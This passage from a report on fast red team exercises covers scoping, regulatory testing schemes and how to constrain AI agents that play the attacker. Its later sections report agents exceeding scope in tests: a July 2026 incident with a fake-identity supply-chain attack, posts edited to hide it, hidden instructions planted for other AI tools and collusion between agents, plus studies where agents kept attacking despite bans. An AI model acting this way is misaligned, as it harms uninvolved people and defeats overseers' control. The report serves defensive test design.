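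Attacks through a supplier are much harder to arrange. Bitdefender leaves them out because they need the supplier's authorisation and more time than most exercises allow. CISA also says regular tests rarely cover paths between organisations, partly because of legal agreements and unclear ownership. The exercise report should list these paths as untested, since a real attacker would not need permission to use them.

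### Who may contain the attack, and how?

Fabian asks whether an organisation's controls have to wait for a person before they act. The scope should specify which containment actions have to wait, because a ten-minute delay for approval can use up a third of the average breakout time.

At the government services organisation, analysts had no written procedure for escalating alerts and tended to wait when they were unsure. CISA recommends giving SOC staff clear authority to contain incidents. Account systems may need the most attention. Semperis found that 90% of organisations' plans for attacks on these systems covered finding weaknesses, but only 45% included procedures for fixing them.

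Some actions are too risky in a test. Hencinski and colleagues give the example of a database account that an attacker is using to move between machines. Disabling it would hinder the attacker but could also bring down an important application. In *Red Team Engagement Guide*, Lang (2019) suggests letting defenders investigate freely and stepping in before they restart critical systems, wipe and rebuild machines, or alert senior management. Isolating a laptop is usually safer than rebuilding it, because rebuilding can leave an employee unable to work for hours or days.

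For risky actions, GitLab has a useful alternative called virtual containment, in which the testers give up their access to a system as though the defenders had cut it off. In a timed exercise, the clock should run until the real action would have taken effect. If a rehearsal shows that disabling an account takes three minutes to affect every cloud service, the testers should keep their access for three minutes after the defenders order it disabled.

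The ECB wants the control team to stop an escalation only if it would harm the business or wrongly involve outside parties, such as the police. In a fast exercise, the control team has to set these limits in advance. The ECB's minimum of one status meeting a week is far too infrequent for an attack that lasts an hour, so the control team should sit with the testers and follow every step as it happens.

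Executives can rarely help in the first half hour, but they will have to decide later whether to tell customers or shut down a service. IBM's *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* describes an exercise that combines a simulated AI-driven attack with crisis training for technical and business leaders. This is a reasonable way to practise the slower decisions, provided the fast part of the exercise doesn't pause for them.

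### Why asking "Is this a test?" spoils the timing

Defenders who know that their organisation runs red team exercises will often suspect that an attack is one. Suppose an attack takes 40 minutes and the SOC gets an alert after 10. If someone then asks the red team whether it is responsible and the answer takes 15 minutes, the attack will be 25 minutes in by the time the SOC knows.

If the testers pause while the defenders wait for an answer, the defenders have 45 minutes to stop the attack instead of 30. GitLab's rules require a pause when an authorised person asks for one, which is sensible for safety but gives the defenders time that a real attacker would not. If the attack continues while the defenders wait, they have only 15 minutes left. The results should include this delay, because the same staff might ask the same question during a real attack. Expel has sometimes waited more than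 12 hours for confirmation.

The simplest rule is for defenders to contain the activity first and ask later whether it was part of the exercise. GitLab tells everyone to treat suspicious activity as real, and its red team neither confirms nor denies involvement except to a few designated people. The control team can check an alert without involving the SOC if it has the testers' live log and a list of the addresses and files they are using. If the activity doesn't come from the testers, the exercise stops and the defenders keep responding to what may be a real attack.

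These messages should not travel over the network under test. CISA's red team read SOC employees' email at the government services organisation to see whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

Sources disagree about how much to tell defenders beforehand. The ECB wants nobody outside the control team to know about a test, while Hencinski and colleagues think it is better for more people to know. For fast runs, the organisation can announce that exercises will happen during the year and that it won't punish anyone for isolating a machine. It should keep the dates, starting points and objectives secret.

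### A worked scope for a mid-sized company

A hypothetical furniture wholesaler has 700 employees. Two security analysts work during the day, and an outside provider watches alerts at night and at weekends. Email and files are in the cloud, while the order system runs on the company's own servers.

The exercise tests whether an attacker who controls an accounts clerk's laptop can take customer records from the cloud file store before the company contains the attack. The testers try to copy dummy records that they have placed in the store. The directors have agreed to pay for automated containment if the testers succeed.

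| Event | Slow run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' program runs on the laptop | 0 | 0 |
| Password theft | 2 hours | 15 min |
| First login to the server that manages accounts | 3 h 24 min | 29 min |
| Administrator access to the file store | 48 hours | 50 min |
| Copying begins | 79 hours | 72 min |
| Copying ends | 82 hours | 92 min |

The times for the login to the account server and the start of copying are based on the published figures above, and the other times are estimates. The slow run starts at 9 a.m. on a Monday and ends on Thursday evening. Three fast runs follow over the next month, at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, 1 a.m. on a Thursday and 11:30 p.m. on a Saturday. A fourth fast run adds a second path through a stolen cloud account.

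The company also decides what its defenders may do:

| Action | In the exercise | Who may approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Real | Any analyst, including the provider's |
| Disable an employee's account and end its sessions | Real | Any analyst by day, the on-call IT manager at night |
| Disable an account that runs software | Virtual | On-call IT manager |
| Isolate an order system server | Virtual | On-call IT manager |
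| Disconnect the whole company from the internet | Not allowed | The control team stops the run |

The control team stops a run immediately if any of these things happens:

- The order system slows down or fails.
- The testers reach a machine outside the agreed list.
- An alert appears that does not match the testers' log.
- The control team loses contact with the testers for two minutes.
- Someone is about to call the police, a regulator or a customer about the attack.

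To pass the slow run, the defenders must contain the attack before copying begins. If there is no useful alert, the company cancels the fast runs and pays for purple teaming instead.

The fast runs have two deadlines. Containment within 29 minutes keeps the attacker on the first laptop, and containment within 72 minutes protects the data. The company passes if it meets the 72-minute deadline in every fast run and the 29-minute deadline in at least two of the three runs with one path. It also sets a limit for each part of the response, assuming that the password theft causes the first alert:

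| Step | Limit | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| Password theft | – | 15 min |
| Alert appears | 3 min | 18 min |
| Analyst decides what to do | 5 min | 23 min |
| Manager approves, if necessary | 2 min | 25 min |
| Action takes effect | 3 min | 28 min |

Suppose an alert appears 17 minutes into the attack on the Saturday night. At 22 minutes, the provider's analyst decides to disable the clerk's account and phones the on-call manager, who answers and approves at 46 minutes. The account stops working at 49 minutes. By then the attacker has reached the account server, but no data has left.

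The company met the 72-minute deadline but missed the 29-minute one. Detection and analysis were within their limits, but approval took 24 minutes instead of two. Letting the provider disable employees' accounts without a phone call would have contained the attack after 25 minutes, four minutes before the attacker left the laptop.

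## Can regulators' testing schemes accommodate an attack that lasts minutes?

A bank can include an attack that lasts minutes in the tests that European and British regulators require. The EU rules set a minimum length for the attack phase but not for a single attack, so a bank can run several fast attacks within that phase. However, no rule requires a bank to include a fast attack or to report how long its defenders took to contain it, and up to three years can pass before the next mandatory test.

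### Who has to take the tests

Financial regulators use the term "threat-led penetration tests" for red team exercises in which testers attack a firm's live systems and imitate the attackers most likely to target it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms withstand IT failures and attacks, requires certain firms to take such a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

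The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which apply to the most important banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, leading exchanges, the largest insurers and the institutions that settle trades. Authorities can exempt a firm whose size or risk does not justify a test.

The Commission based its rules on TIBER-EU, which the ECB first published in 2018 and revised in early 2025 to match DORA. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a handbook for the mandatory tests, and firms can also use it voluntarily. In November 2025 the ECB added a separate *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) for the large banks it supervises.

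The UK has had its own scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the scheme's 2024 guide, sets no fixed interval between tests. A firm takes a test when its regulator asks for one, when it volunteers and the regulator agrees, or after an incident.

| | EU rules and TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every three years | No fixed interval |
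| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including planning and review |
| Testers | Minimum experience and references | Accredited companies with certified staff |
| Purple teaming | Within 10 weeks of the attack phase | Not one of the scheme's stages |
| Pass or fail | No | No |

### From notification to repair plan

A mandatory EU test begins when the authority notifies the firm. The firm then has six months to submit a scope that names the business functions to test. During this time it also forms a control team and hires the testers and a threat intelligence provider.

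The provider works out which attackers are likely to target the firm and what they could learn about it, such as leaked passwords or exposed software. The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios from the provider's proposals, which together must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the confidentiality of information. The testers spend two or three weeks turning the scenarios into a plan and then attack for at least 12 weeks.

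After the attack phase, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders must finish theirs within ten weeks of the end of the attack. The two sides also replay the attack and hold a purple teaming exercise within those ten weeks. Once the authority has checked both reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan.

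If a firm uses its full six months to prepare, the process takes more than a year, even without the authority's checks:

26 + (4 to 6) + (2 to 3) + 12 + 10 + 8 = 62 to 65 weeks

CBEST's phases add up to about 34 weeks, although the Bank of England puts the average project at 9 to 12 months.

Both schemes assume that real attackers have more time than testers. Their guides point out that an attacker may prepare for months, and at the end of a test the testers discuss what they could have achieved with more time and resources. A firm worried about fast attacks also needs to know whether its defenders would have stopped the same attack if it had taken less time.

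### Where a fast attack fits

The threat intelligence can specify how fast the attacker moves. The rules require only a broad schedule for each scenario, but nothing prevents the testers from timing every stage in minutes.

One scenario may depart from known threats. The ECB calls this *scenario-X* and intends it partly for methods that experts expect but nobody has used yet. The firm can convert an existing scenario into a scenario-X during the attack phase if the authority and the testers agree. Since the ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks, a provider can present an AI-driven attack on a bank as a known threat and leave scenario-X for something more speculative, although it would have to take the timings from other cases.

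Twelve weeks is 2,016 hours, and four 92-minute runs like those in the wholesaler example would take just over six hours. The firm therefore has time to run an attack path slowly and then repeat it quickly within one attack phase.

Starting inside the network is harder to arrange under the EU rules. The scenarios must cover the whole attack, and control teams may give leg-ups only when the testers cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. The testers could sensibly try to break in during the slow run, then start the fast run from the access they gained or, if they have not broken in by an agreed deadline, from a leg-up.

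CBEST makes it easier to start a test inside the network because its scenarios can include a malicious employee. The control group can give the testers a realistic account and a real work device. The Bank of England values these scenarios because they test internal controls, which may be weaker than those at the network's edge.

The ECB advises against leg-ups that switch off security controls or give the testers direct access to their objective. This protects the result of a fast test. If software isolates the first laptop after two minutes, the testers shouldn't ask the firm to turn the software off so the attack can continue.

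A fast run leaves no time for new approvals. Under the EU rules, the head of the control team and the authority's test managers must agree to any change to the timetable, scope or targets. They should settle the leg-ups and stopping conditions beforehand, and a test manager should be on call during the run. The firm's risk assessment must also consider disruption caused by the defenders, so it is a good place to state which machines the defenders may actually isolate.

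Purple teaming lets the firm repeat the attack at several speeds. The European Commission allows testers and defenders to try alternative scenarios on live systems at this stage. They could measure, for example, how long a stolen account keeps working after an analyst disables it. The defenders will be expecting the attack, so they will probably respond faster than they would on an ordinary night shift. The defenders' report and the purple teaming share a ten-week deadline, so a firm that wants several sessions should finish the report early.

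### Where the rules get in the way

#### Secrecy and repeated runs

The EU rules restrict knowledge of a test, including one that is only planned, to people who need it. The Commission reasons that staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. Secrecy matters even more in a fast exercise.

But secrecy makes it hard to repeat a run. When defenders detect the testers, the control team must propose a way to continue without revealing the test, and the authority must approve it. Until the attack phase ends, the defenders may spend days investigating what they believe is a real intrusion.

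The ECB tells testers to consider the risk of detection when ordering the scenarios, which is another reason to leave fast, noisy runs until last. The Commission also describes a "catch-and-release" method, in which testers resume after the defenders detect them. This is a form of purple teaming, so firms can use it during the attack phase only as a last resort.

A hypothetical bank could arrange its 12 weeks like this:

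| Weeks | Scenario | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | A spy searches for confidential customer data | Slow |
| 4 to 8 | A criminal tries to alter payment instructions | Slow |
| 9 | A ransomware group reaches the point where it could encrypt servers | Slow |
| 10 to 12 | The ransomware attack again, from three different laptops and on different shifts | Fast |

The bank should not announce that a mandatory test is due that year, even if it keeps the date secret. In CBEST, a firm that tells its SOC about the test may be manipulating the result, and the testers must report their suspicions to the regulator. A permanent rule to treat suspicious activity as real would not reveal the test.

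#### Qualifications written for people

Under the EU rules, an external testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Between them, the team members must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. The testing company must provide five references and have insurance against misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can hire testers who don't meet these requirements, if it deals with the added risk.

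CBEST accredits the testing companies, which must employ people certified by CREST, an industry body. These people sign off all major activities.

Neither set of qualifications includes requirements that an AI agent must meet before it attacks a live payments system, but the rules don't exclude agents. Under the CBEST guide, testers are expected to use "manual and automated techniques", and the EU prohibition on uncontrolled changes to data or systems applies whatever tool they use. On a plain reading, a qualified team may use an agent and remains responsible for what it does, though a team can qualify without ever having run one.

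An agent that uses a commercial model on the developer's servers also creates a secrecy problem, because the developer may receive details of the bank's systems and even its passwords. The EU rules limit information about the test to the control team, the firm's management, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority. They do not mention model developers, so a bank should consult its authority before the testers use such an agent.

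#### Reports about the attack path

The testers' report must cover the objectives they reached, the paths and techniques they tried, and the weaknesses they found. The defenders' report must list the actions they detected at each step, with the matching log entries. The EU rules do not require either report to state how long detection or containment took.

The ECB partly fills this gap by expecting both reports to include a timeline of events and detections. Readers can use it to calculate the time to detect and, if it also covers the response, the time to contain. But the summary that the firm later sends to the authority only has to list "blue team detections, if any" (the blue team is the defenders). A SOC that detected every stage too late could look as good in this summary as one that stopped the attack.

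This omission is odd because the same regulation requires authorities to consider, when deciding which firms to test, whether a firm can detect events in real time and respond promptly.

Response times fit more naturally into CBEST. Its testers assess the firm's detection and response separately, using numerical and qualitative measures, and interview the SOC after the attack. The EU lists are minimum contents, so a European bank can add response times voluntarily.

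#### Three years between tests

The ECB gives cost and labour as the reasons for the usual three-year interval between tests, and describes the tests as "snapshots". The average breakout time reported by CrowdStrike fell by 40% in one year, so a bank's result could be out of date long before its next test.

Between mandatory tests, a bank can run its own fast exercises without the 12-week attack phase or the authority's approval. It could use the mandatory test to compare in detail how it responds to slow and fast attacks, then repeat a fast run every few months to check whether the repairs worked.

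### What regulators said about AI in 2026

Regulators warned several times in 2026 about AI-driven attacks. But the ECB, the European supervisory authorities, the Bank of England, the NCSC and CISA do not appear to have published guidance for mandatory tests on imitating AI-driven attackers or using AI agents.

The UK's clearest warning came on 15 May, in a joint statement by the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* quotes them as saying that current models already exceed a skilled practitioner's abilities, at much higher speed and lower cost. The FCA text advises firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. A bank that follows this advice needs to test its new defences against an attack that moves at that speed,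 but the CBEST guide does not call for such a test.

Regulation can also delay the repairs that a fast test shows are needed. ESRB (2026), a report by the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, acknowledges that the required checks on changes to IT systems protect stability but may slow the introduction of new defences. A bank that decides to let software isolate its servers could therefore wait months for the change to take effect.

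Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has warned of new difficulties if firms' "change, testing and recovery processes" cannot adapt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. Bailey was also discussing faster software updates, so "testing" may mean checks on those updates rather than red team exercises.

The FCA has also reviewed how firms are preparing for AI-driven attacks. According to Linklaters, it found that the value of testing frontier models depends on a firm's operating environment, and that finding more vulnerabilities may create bottlenecks. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* gives practical advice on controlled use of the models, but for defence.

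The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test examines how financial firms would respond to serious cyber incidents and the resulting disruption. It is separate from CBEST, so it does not change what CBEST's testers have to do.

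## Should a human, a script or an AI agent play the attacker, and how is it kept within limits?

A script with a person in charge is usually the best attacker for the timed runs of a fast exercise, because it takes the same steps at the same speed every time. An AI agent under human direction is more useful before those runs, for finding attack paths, and after them, for testing how defenders cope with an attacker who changes plan. Few organisations should let an agent work alone on a live network yet. In recent tests, agents attacked people and systems unrelated to their task, and written instructions did not reliably prevent this. The network itself therefore has to block forbidden actions.

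### Four ways to produce a fast attack

| Attacker | Realism | Adaptation | Repeatability | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with prepared automation | Close to many current criminals | Good, but takes minutes | Moderate | Skilled staff for every run | Good |
| Fixed script | Good until a defence blocks it | Only what its author wrote in | High | High to design, low to repeat | Very good |
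| Autonomous agent | Close to the agent-run intrusions of 2026 | Within seconds | Low | Low per run, plus supervision | Poor without technical limits |
| Agent directed by people | Close to criminals who use agents as tools | Fast, except when a person has to decide | Low to moderate | Staff, and a little for the model | Depends heavily on the person |

Testers can script the quick stages in advance and take over by hand when something unexpected happens. They can find another route after a setback, though this may take several minutes, and they rarely do exactly the same thing twice.

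A fixed script removes most of this variation. Caldera, for example, works through a profile of known techniques, so an organisation can replay one attack at two speeds and attribute any difference in results mainly to speed. But a script can try only the alternatives its author wrote into it, so defenders who contain it have stopped a less flexible attacker than an AI agent.

Most of the work in scripting an attack seems to be in the design. Two attack paths for the Singaporean defence exercise took 30 person-months. That network had 46 machines, so a company that needs one path through a few machines should need much less time. Tung and colleagues shortened the work by having language models try each technique separately and then join the successful ones into a path. Participants in the exercise found the resulting attacks about as believable and challenging as those designed by people.

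Tung and colleagues' system, AEGIS, had full access to every machine, which a real attacker would not have. When they gave two existing agent tools the same network without that access, neither reached lateral movement in three runs. Both tools used a 2025 model, so newer agents would probably get further. Still, exercise designers can look up what their machines run, so an agent can help them build the attack in advance and a script can carry it out on the day. The script should include the searching a real attacker would have to do, so that defenders see the alerts it triggers.

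### What people add to an agent, and what they miss

Most penetration testers already work with language models. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with testing experience and found that 159 had used such tools in the previous year. Sixty of the users mainly gave the model a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps, but 46 of those 60 still had to intervene. Even if a model could do the whole job, 85% of respondents would keep people involved, most often to control risk. The respondents were volunteers from security communities, and nearly all answered from mainland China, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

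The researchers also ran a trial with 40 people in 20 pairs of similar experience. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other had no language model. Each person had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same isolated network. The researchers then ran the agent once on its own.

| | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
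| Valid findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Score | 26.75 on average | 65.95 on average | 76 |
| Found weaknesses on internal machines | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Attacked something out of scope | 2 people | 15 people | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

The agent scored well on its own but never got past the outward-facing part of the network. It kept working on one website, where it found many weaknesses, but none got it further into the network. One participant whose agent stalled on the same website told it to try another application, and it got in. This comparison uses a single run of one model, and AISI's strongest agents took over Zero Energy without help, so it does not prove that agents always need a person.

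Adding an agent also doesn't always improve the attack. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI. Of the 13 assisted people who reached internal machines, 12 got in through the same application. Two unassisted people broke in through a network gateway that no assisted participant exploited. An organisation that always tests with the same model may therefore keep testing the same entrance, even if the steps vary between runs.

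The model cost only about 5% of the roughly $150 that each participant received. But experts had to check 411 claimed findings from the assisted group, compared with 139 from the other group. They rejected about a quarter of the assisted group's findings and a fifth of the other group's. Some reports attributed findings to the wrong machine. Checking agents' findings therefore takes up some of the labour they save during the attack.

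#### People did not keep the agents within scope

All 20 assisted participants told the agent at the start which systems it could attack, yet 15 of them had out-of-scope actions on record. Four participants accounted for 440 of the 505 actions, so the person in charge probably made a large difference.

In one run, the agent was checking two permitted parts of the network when it found a third and tested that too, without asking. In another, it offered an out-of-scope network as one of several options. When the participant picked it, the agent treated the choice as permission and carried on even after recognising that the original scope did not include that network. Human approval therefore offers little protection if the person approves without checking that the target is in scope.

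The survey found a similar pattern. Among testers who mainly gave the model a whole goal, 43% named straying out of scope as one of their two most frequent problems, compared with 6% of those who used it only for small pieces of help. The latter group had just 18 people.

#### Approving every action takes too long

Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes a system with tighter limits. One agent decides what to do next and passes the work to specialist agents. The system checks every action against the authorised scope and reports out-of-scope discoveries without probing them. A tester currently approves every test on a running system. Ordinary scripts do mechanical work, such as looking up addresses, because a model would cost more and add nothing.

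Rapid7 sells red teaming, and it reports "exceptional results" without giving figures. Its account is useful evidence that a testing team can work this way, but not that such a team finds more than others do.

Approving each action would also spoil a fast run. If an agent proposes 100 actions and a person takes 30 seconds over each, the attack gains 50 minutes of waiting, more than half the length of the wholesaler's 92-minute run. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people stepped in much less often:

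1,131 interventions ÷ 20 people ÷ 8 hours ≈ 7 per hour

That is one every eight and a half minutes, or about three during the 29-minute average breakout time CrowdStrike reports. People directing a fast agent therefore have to make most of their decisions beforehand, by approving a list of targets and kinds of action, so that they can concentrate on the exceptions during the run.

### Which attacker for which run?

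A good sequence starts on a copy of the network, where testers and an agent look for attack paths. The testers turn the most instructive path into a script and use it for both the slow run and the fast ones. A directed agent can then carry out the last run, which has no timetable.

An autonomous agent should stay on a cyber range or an isolated copy of the network. If the copy sends its logs to the real SOC, the analysts can still practise against the agent, although they will know that no real system is at risk. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), recommends giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows. An organisation might require several directed runs in which the agent attempts nothing out of scope before considering an autonomous run on the live network.

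The tested company would be responsible if an AI agent damaged the order system or attacked a third party, so it has a reason for caution that criminals don't have. There is still a reasonable argument for loosening supervision faster, because real attackers already let agents run unsupervised and a closely supervised agent is a slower and more cautious opponent.

### The AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

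AISI's own tests provide the best-documented case of agents going beyond the scope of an attack exercise. In July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges, the institute ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

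AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run out of 35.

The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. An agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project, then created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools to follow. One left public messages offering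 to cooperate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert, because no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

#### Why it happened

The agents went out of scope while trying to complete a difficult task. A mistake in some of the prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but this is only part of the explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to keep away from real people or to use the internet only for tools, because earlier models had not seemed to need such rules.

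No one was watching the runs live either. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring raised the alert. AISI contained the incident within an hour of that alert.

A company exercise could put an agent under the same pressure even if the prompt contains no mistakes. If the defenders contain the attack, no permitted route to the objective remains, and a persistent agent may start looking for forbidden ones. The run should therefore end automatically at containment. The agent should also be allowed to give up and report "no route found" as a valid result.

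### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

Clearer instructions would probably have helped a lot, but not enough to rely on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment in the supply-chain attack before the agent submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers edited this summary and let the agent continue in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone.

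The researchers added up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they asked it directly, it usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit ban cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%. The experiment began with an agent that was already about to attack, so 12% doesn't estimate the rate in an ordinary run. The ban was also in the summary, while testers would normally put it in the original instructions. Even so, a company with real customers on its network needs a stronger safeguard than a ban. The problem also isn't limited to one model, since six of the seven tested this way frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the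 attack would harm real people.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave for this was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but human programmers keep such files too. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning could accept a justification like this, so it should compare each action with the authorised scope, whatever reason the agent gives.

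The instructions given to an agent can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, and later found the fourth in a set of runs that the search had missed.

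Testers should still write clear instructions, which takes almost no effort. For a live network, they should state that the company and its staff are real, list the permitted systems, and forbid contact with anyone outside the exercise.

### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

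Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and staff must justify each decision to grant it. AISI also introduced live monitoring, intended to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Test designers must now assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and they must limit in advance what it could do. Extra checks should confirm that the intended solution works. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

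### Limits for a live company network

A company's network can't be isolated like a cyber range, because staff are using it. *Securing AI testing environments*, which ASD published in November 2026, recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly and a rehearsed emergency shutdown, and warns against relying on prompts alone to constrain an agent. The guidance doesn't cover live production systems, so companies that run exercises on them have to adapt it themselves.

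The table shows how the furniture wholesaler might limit a directed agent in its final run.

| Control | The wholesaler's setting | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | The agent can reach only the listed systems and the servers that run its model | A real attacker could use other routes, such as a supplier |
| Short-lived credentials | The starting account expires after two hours | The run can't test an intruder who returns weeks later |
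| Rate limits | Two failed logins per account per hour | The attack causes fewer alerts than a careless attacker would |
| Limits on destructive actions | The agent copies dummy records and deletes or encrypts nothing | Defenders never see late signs such as mass changes to files |
| Full action log | Testers store it where the agent cannot change it | Almost none |
| Automatic stop | Access ends if the control team's signal is missing for five seconds | A brief fault can end a good run |
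| Clean-up | Testers remove everything after each run | Later runs can't use what earlier ones left behind |

#### Scope that the network enforces

Yu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions against a list of authorised targets and sending its traffic through a gateway that blocks everything else. This works well while the agent operates from the testers' machine, but once it controls an employee's laptop, its connections start there and bypass the gateway.

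The laptop therefore needs its own rules about which systems it can contact, and every command to it should go through a server that checks the target first. The testers should also ban programs that spread by themselves, because the server can't check the targets of a program that no longer needs commands. Cloud services need a different limit, because many customers may share the same addresses. For these services, the testers can restrict what the agent's account can open.

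The agent may need a connection to the company that runs its model, but it doesn't need the rest of the internet, because testers can load its tools beforehand. Without wider access, though, it can't look up an unfamiliar system or fetch a new tool during the exercise, as a real attacker could.

Before each run, someone should try to reach several forbidden addresses from the agent's machine and from the starting laptop. Such a check could have caught the configuration error in Anthropic's four cases. Extra rules on the laptop may slow the attack or reveal the test to an observant analyst. If a test limit blocks the agent during a run, the log should record the block separately so the defenders don't get credit for it.

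#### Credentials that expire

Expiry dates work only for accounts that the testers supply. If the agent steals an employee's real password, it will keep working after the run unless someone changes it. The control team should list stolen credentials as they appear and arrange for staff to replace them when the exercise ends.

For a higher-risk account, such as one that administers the whole network, the testers can plant a substitute that looks like an administrator's account but controls only a few listed systems. An experienced attacker might notice the difference, and the run won't show everything the attacker could have reached with the real account.

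#### Slower where it matters

The testers should limit only the actions that can cause trouble, such as login attempts and heavy scanning, because a single limit on all activity would defeat the purpose of a fast exercise. If the wholesaler locks accounts after five failed logins, limiting the testers to two leaves the employee three attempts.

This limit makes the test harder for the defenders in one respect, because the agent won't lock the large number of accounts that can reveal a careless agent. Failing to detect it is therefore slightly less serious than it looks. TrustedSec notes that operators can choose to give up speed and breadth to be quieter, so the limited agent still resembles some real attackers.

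Destructive actions need a stricter rule. Rapid7's system classifies proposed actions as destructive, non-destructive or ambiguous, and a person must approve all but the non-destructive ones. In a fast run there is no time to approve each action, so the testers should approve a short list of actions in advance and have the system refuse everything else. Instead of encrypting a server, the agent can record that it could have done so.

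#### A log that the agent cannot edit

The server that relays commands should record each one with its time, target and result, because an agent's own account is not enough. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, one AI-assisted report attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. In AISI's incident, the agent altered its earlier public posts.

Too many records can make a test harder to review. The 20 assisted participants in the trial left 2,250 files of records, and reviewers often had to piece together the evidence for a single finding from several of them. A numbered entry for each action, which the report can cite, would save much of this work.

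#### A stop faster than the next step

People cannot stop a fast agent before its next action. At the 1,500 commands an hour that CrowdStrike reports, an agent issues one every 2.4 seconds:

commands after a problem = commands per minute × minutes until the stop

If a member of the control team takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and press a button, the agent issues about 12 more commands. The wholesaler's original rule stops a run when the control team loses contact with the testers for two minutes. An agent could issue 50 commands in that time, so the rule works for testers who follow a timetable but not for an agent.

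The check before each action should therefore block anything the testers can forbid in advance. The stop is for harm that nobody predicted, such as a permitted query that slows the order system. It should work without the agent's cooperation. The control team's computer can send a signal every second, and the command server and the starting laptop can cut the agent's connections if five seconds pass without one. At 1,500 commands an hour, the agent could run about two more commands in those five seconds.

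The emergency stop should cut network connections first and disable accounts afterwards, because disabling an account can take minutes to affect every cloud service. It must also end any sub-agents and cancel commands that are waiting to run. The control team should rehearse this on the live network with a harmless program before the agent runs there, and measure how long it takes.

A very sensitive stop will sometimes end a run because of a brief network fault. Little is lost if the run takes only an hour or two, since the company can repeat it another night.

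#### Clean-up after every run

AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. Clean-up should be easier for a company if its agent never left the network, but staff still have to work from the log. They remove new accounts, programs and login keys, restore changed settings, replace stolen passwords, and check each machine the agent touched.

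They should do this between runs as well as at the end. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had created, so their runs no longer began from the same position. Leftovers would distort a comparison between the wholesaler's runs in the same way. A real intruder could also find leftover access, and the company can test this in a separate run that starts with an old login key in place.

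Clean-up can also destroy evidence that the defenders are still investigating, so the control team should copy the relevant records and files first. If more secret runs are to follow, the team should make the removal look like routine maintenance.

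## How should detection and response times be measured?

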